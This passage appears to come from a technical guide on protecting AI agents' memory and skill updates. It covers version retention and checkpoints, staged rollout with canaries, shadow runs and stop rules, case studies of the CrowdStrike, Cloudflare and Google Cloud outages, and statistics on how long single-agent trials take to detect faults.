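Anthropic also saves a version of each memory whenever it changes. It keeps these versions for 30 days, and recent ones for longer. Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire* confirms that they remain if the agent deletes the memory, but not if someone deletes the whole store. There is no restore command, so a developer has to write the old text back one memory at a time. A store can hold 2,000 memories, so it makes sense to write and test a script for this in advance.

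Hermes' checkpoints are off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that when they are on, Hermes takes a checkpoint before the agent edits a file or runs certain destructive commands, at most once per folder in each turn. A Python script that deletes files isn't on the list of triggers. If Hermes fails to take a checkpoint, the agent makes its change anyway.

The restoration itself is well designed. Hermes saves the current state first, so the user can undo a mistaken rollback. It skips files that the user has edited since the agent last wrote them. It also rolls back the conversation along with the files, removing the latest turn so that what the agent remembers matches the files.

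Retention is weaker, because Hermes keeps only 20 checkpoints per project, which a busy agent could use up in an afternoon. If nobody works on the project for seven days, automatic cleanup deletes its checkpoints. Hermes also keeps only two of the curator's snapshots of skills. It takes one before each weekly merging pass, so an owner has about two weeks to notice a bad merge, or less if there are extra runs.

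| Design | What it saves | How long it lasts | Could the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreams | The whole old memory store | Until the developer deletes it | Only with access to Anthropic's programming interface, once the store is detached |
| Anthropic's memory versions | Each change to each memory | 30 days, longer for recent versions | Only by deleting the whole store through the same interface |
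| Hermes checkpoints | Project files | The last 20, or seven days without activity | Probably, if it can run commands on the user's machine |
| Hermes curator snapshots | The active skills | The last two | Probably, for the same reason |

The last column contains inferences from the documentation. Hermes stores its checkpoints and skill snapshots in its own folder on the user's machine, so one careless command could delete the agent's files and every earlier version of them. Running the agent's commands in a container, which isolates them from the rest of the machine, would reduce that danger, but Hermes doesn't checkpoint files inside containers.

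A separate copy is the better design for a memory routine, because the routine runs only once a night, the files are small, and nobody has to predict which commands might do damage. Checkpoints are more practical for an agent that edits a large project hundreds of times a day. An owner who relies on checkpoints should turn them on and copy them every night to storage that the agent has no password for.

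## Staged rollout

Staged rollout limits how much a bad change can affect before it is rolled back, because only a small share of machines, users or tasks gets the change at first. Large operators routinely release new software this way. In three well-known outages, a change either skipped the stages or spread beyond the stage it should have stayed in, and an agent's memory edits could easily do the same.

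### Canaries, shadow runs and switches

A canary is the small share of a live service that gets a change first. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers compare with a control, the part of the service still running the old version. If a new version fails 20% of its requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, its failures amount to 1% of all requests. Engineers have to measure the two groups separately, because an overall error rate of 1% might look like normal variation.

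In a shadow run, the new version receives the same requests as the live one and answers them, but nothing acts on its answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the shadow run before the canary. In the shop example, the agent would answer customers from its old memory while a copy with the new memory wrote its answers to a log. The false refund approval would appear in the log, but the shop would not pay out the $400.

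A switch lets an operator turn a change off quickly, but it doesn't test the change or undo its effects, and using it can cause problems too. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each web request its firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) reports that this triggered a years-old bug. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The engineers had staged the size increase, which looked risky, but not the shutdown of the tool. An agent's owner should therefore try turning off a routine on a copy of the agent before an emergency requires it.

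### Share, measurements, waiting time and stop rule

The operator first chooses how to limit the new version. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) starts new versions of an agent at 1–5% of traffic, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% for a changed prompt. Lonkar also suggests limiting which tools the new version can use, how many calls it can make and which data it can reach. An operator can use these limits instead of limiting traffic. For example, a support agent that can't send payments could try its new memory on every conversation with much less risk.

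Google advises choosing the few measurements that best reflect problems users would notice, perhaps no more than a dozen. Noisy measurements cause false alarms, which lead people to ignore the canary or switch it off. Google also warns against comparing a service before and after a change, since customers may behave differently on a Monday than they did at the weekend. Running the old and new versions at the same time avoids this problem.

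The waiting time should cover at least one complete task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 24 to 48 hours, but a refund dispute can take two weeks to settle. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the conditions that prompted an update may also distort its trial. If a delivery strike led the shop's agent to remember that parcels arrive late, a trial during the strike would make that memory seem worth keeping.

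The stop rule specifies which results end the trial and which person or program can end it. One unapproved payment should be enough to end the trial. Ordinary mistakes need a higher threshold, because an agent that already fails 5% of its tasks has a 99% chance of failing at least once in 100 tasks, even if the change is harmless.

### A detection rule that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company also sent out "Rapid Response Content", files listing behaviour for the program to look for, which it classed as configuration data,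 not code. An automatic checker examined these files, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but its program supplied only 20 values to match against them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch went unnoticed. The tests and the first live rules had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule with a specific value in that field. The checker approved the rule because it was wrongly designed to expect the program to supply all 21 values. When the program looked for the last value, it read beyond the end of its data and Windows crashed.

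CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. According to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, it had by then crashed more than eight million devices, or roughly 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing the file protected only machines that hadn't yet received it. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

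CrowdStrike had trusted the new rule partly because four earlier ones had worked, but those were poor evidence because none had used the faulty field. Similarly, a memory routine may run safely for 50 nights without ever rewriting a note about a refund, so its record doesn't show that it would rewrite one safely.

The company corrected the number of values and made the program check for missing ones. It now releases new rules to a canary and then to progressively larger groups, waiting after each step. Customers can now choose when and where to install the rules. Since a crashed machine may be unable to report an error, this kind of canary also has to count machines that stop reporting.

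### A file that Cloudflare rebuilt every five minutes

Cloudflare scores web requests by how likely they are to come from bots. The scoring model needs a file that lists the request traits it uses. A job rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to the whole network.

On 18 November 2025, engineers were gradually changing permissions in the database that the job queries. In the parts they had changed, the query also returned duplicate entries from a second set of tables. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software that handles customers' traffic had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file past that limit, and the software failed.

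The database change was gradual, but each file went everywhere. A rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database it used, so at first the whole network kept failing and recovering. Cloudflare (2025) says that this pattern led engineers to suspect an attack. They stopped the job at 14:24 UTC and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The last services recovered at 17:06. (Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a later repair plan, gives the outage as about two hours and ten minutes.)

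An older version of the software kept running without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real visitors. A canary that counted only errors would have missed this.

Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare already released software in stages but let configuration changes skip the stages. It did this to respond quickly to attackers, though *Code Orange* concedes that near-instant changes are "rarely necessary". In 2026, Cloudflare finished a system called Snapstone that releases data files and settings gradually, monitors the results and rolls back automatically. Cloudflare also made its software keep using the last good file when it can't read a new one. Agents' owners could easily copy this by having an agent start with yesterday's memory if today's won't load.

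### Maintenance that spread beyond one location

Google's data centres have software that automatically moves or stops programs before maintenance on power or network equipment. On 2 June 2019, the software started maintenance in one location but stopped the programs that control Google's network in several locations.

Google Cloud (2019) attributes this to two wrong settings and a bug. One setting caused the automation to stop the network control programs during maintenance instead of moving them. The other made the groups of machines running those programs eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the automation stop several such groups at once, even when they were in different places.

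The network could run for a few minutes without its control programs, so a check immediately after the change might have found nothing wrong. The network then lost much of its capacity. Engineers got an alert within two minutes of the failure, but the tools they needed for diagnosis ran over the same congested network. They stopped the automation at 13:01 Pacific time, 76 minutes after the maintenance began. Stopping it didn't restart the control programs, which had also lost their configuration, and full service didn't return until 16:10. The disruption lasted between 3 hours 19 minutes and 4 hours 25 minutes, depending on the region.

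Google kept the automation off until it could prevent simultaneous stops in several locations. It also planned to make its cluster software reject requests for such stops from any source, save the network configuration in each location, and let the network run longer without its control programs.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Cloudflare, 2025 | Google Cloud, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A rule used a value that didn't exist | Duplicate entries made a file too large | Maintenance stopped network control programs |
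| Spread | Over eight million devices | The whole network | Several locations |
| Duration | 78 minutes until withdrawal, days to recover | About three hours for most traffic | 3 h 19 min to 4 h 25 min |
| Main repair | Staged release of rules | Staged release of configuration | A block on stopping several locations at once |

A canary release to even a few machines would probably have revealed CrowdStrike's fault, and most of Cloudflare's, within minutes. But a stage is useful only if the change can't affect anything outside it, so a canary would have helped less at Google, where maintenance was already limited to one location but the software failed to enforce the limit.

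### Memory and skills act like instructions

Memory and skill files can also change what an agent does, even though they look like data. They are usually plain text, and a routine can rewrite them without touching the agent's program. The agent follows a skill step by step, and a note in memory that the owner doesn't mind small payments can change what it buys. An owner should decide whether an edit needs staging by whether it could change the agent's behavior, not by the type of file.

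LinkedIn applies this principle to its customer support agent. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, describe an automated process that typically rewrites the agent's prompts every week. They compare these edits to policy changes, because a prompt can affect when the agent hands a customer over to a person. Each new prompt must pass tests and then a staged rollout. The agent keeps no memory of its own between conversations and gets longer-lived knowledge only from files that LinkedIn has versioned and evaluated. LinkedIn also tries new methods on new, low-traffic tasks before extending them to busy ones.

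### Why one agent needs a month

One part of LinkedIn's two-week trial covered about 88,000 conversations, or over 6,000 a day, while a personal agent might do ten tasks a day.

Suppose a bad change visibly breaks a share *p* of tasks at random. As with test questions about a damaged memory, the chance that *n* trial tasks include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a change breaks 1% of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% after 100 tasks and 95% after 300. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* tasks, where *p* is the fraction of tasks the change breaks.

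| Share of tasks broken | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Days at ten tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

A weekly routine, such as the Hermes curator's merging pass, would change the agent's state four more times during a 30-day trial. A fault that breaks 1% of tasks has only about a 51% chance of appearing in the 70 tasks between two weekly runs. A fault must break at least 4% of tasks to have a 95% chance of appearing before the next weekly run, or at least 26% if the routine runs nightly.

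A smaller share makes the trial longer. If the owner gives the new memory only one task in ten, the other nine are safe, but collecting 300 trial tasks takes 300 days.

The calculation also assumes that the agent has no other failures. If it already fails 5% of tasks and the change raises this to 6%, the owner needs roughly 6,400 tasks with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. LinkedIn's trial would have collected that many in about two days, but one agent doing ten tasks a day would take three and a half years. Live trials of a single agent can catch a memory file that breaks a tenth of the agent's work, but they are nearly useless for detecting subtle damage.

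### Getting an answer before the next run

One response is to make fewer, larger changes. A monthly routine would leave time for 300 tasks, and larger batches were sometimes better in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle tests. But the agent would work with outdated facts for up to a month, and if a trial failed, the owner would have to search dozens of edits for the cause. Google recommends small releases because they are easier to undo.

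The routine could also skip runs when it has little to fix. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents should evolve, argues for updating them when enough evidence has accumulated rather than on a fixed schedule. A reasonable compromise is to update simple facts nightly and save changes to skills and standing instructions for a monthly trial.

Replaying saved tasks gives a much faster answer. Each attempt cost roughly 3 cents in Tayebati and colleagues' experiments, so 300 replays would cost about $9 for each version, and they could finish overnight. The tools have to be simulated, though, because artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers, as Google warns. Saved tasks may also differ from later ones, so replay works best as a first step before live use.

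The owner could also keep an unchanged copy of the agent and give both versions each new task, letting only one act. The owner can then look for differences instead of waiting for a failure, though the number of tasks stays the same. If the old version would ask about a payment and the new one would send it, a single task is enough to alert the owner. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses in clinical and research software, since staff can check the outputs without putting patients at risk.

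Shadow runs work less well for tasks with many steps. If the new version decides to email a supplier, the email isn't sent, so it gets no reply and has to guess at its later steps. As with test questions, the owner has to keep the new version's notes and lookup records away from the live agent. Running two versions also roughly doubles the cost.

The version being tested has to stay the same throughout the canary trial. Lonkar would treat any version that changes itself during the trial as a new candidate. An agent can't stop learning for a month, but it could save new notes in a separate file that both versions read. The owner would merge the notes into the main memory after the trial.

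Owners can also test the routine as a whole instead of each change it makes. LinkedIn randomly assigned users either to its original agent or to a system with automatic updates. The original agent resolved 33.7% of product questions without a person, and the new system resolved 42.7%. The new system also searched for information differently, so the trial doesn't show how much the updates contributed or whether each one was safe. But an owner could run a similar trial for three months, with the routine on in one copy of the agent and off in the other, to find out whether the routine is worth having.

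### A personal agent with no fleet

A person with only one agent can't try a change on other machines first, but can still introduce it in stages by type of task. For the first week, the agent could use its new memory for drafts and research but its old memory for sending email and spending money. A mistake in a draft does little harm, and the owner will probably read the draft anyway. Memories about payments don't get much of a test until the last stage, so the owner should approve the first few payments individually.

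The company that makes the harness can try a new consolidation prompt or model on 1% of users, then compare how often the program rejects rewrites or users restore old versions between that group and everyone else. This tests whether the routine generally works, which one owner could never find out from ten tasks a day. Checking what the routine did last night to one person's notes still requires replays, a comparison with the source, or the owner's attention.

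### Many agents with one memory

Suppose 100 support agents read the same memory store and each does ten tasks a day. Together they do enough work for a canary, since 5% of it is 50 tasks a day, or 300 in six days. But an edit to the shared store reaches all 100 agents at once, much as Cloudflare's file did.

The operator should give the canary group its own copy of the store. Anthropic's Dreams service makes this fairly easy because it already writes its result to a second store, which a developer could attach to a small share of sessions.

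The two groups can still affect each other if they save new notes in the same place. A canary agent might record a false refund approval, and an agent in the control group might then pay the refund. Both groups would look equally bad, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. For this reason, Google recommends also checking absolute measures. For example, the shop could set a limit on total refunds that applies to both groups.

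Keeping each customer in one group for the whole trial, as LinkedIn did with its users, also reduces the mixing. Each group should save its notes to a separate store and label them with the version that wrote them. If the trial succeeds, the operator can merge the notes. If it fails, the operator can check the canary group's notes before keeping any.

### Harm that builds up

Some harm appears only after many changes, as with GPT-5.6 Luna's growing set of approved rules. A canary that compares each version only with the previous one can miss this harm.

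Lonkar's fixed reference version helps, but an operator who sometimes replaces the reference allows a little more loss each time. Lonkar proves that, if all the tests' statistical bounds hold, the total loss on a protected ability is at most

ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

where ε is the loss allowed between the current version and the latest reference, and each ρ is the loss allowed when replacing a reference. Suppose an operator replaces the reference every month and sets every limit at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a year, the limit on the total loss is 0.26, so an agent that started at 0.90 could fall to 0.64 without failing a test. Actual losses would normally be smaller, but the operator should set a limit for the year as well as for each replacement.

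As a direct check, the shop could keep a long-lived control group by leaving one support agent on January's skills and instructions all year and comparing it with the others every month. The shop would need to update that agent's prices and policies by hand. Otherwise, the agent would do worse simply because its information was out of date.
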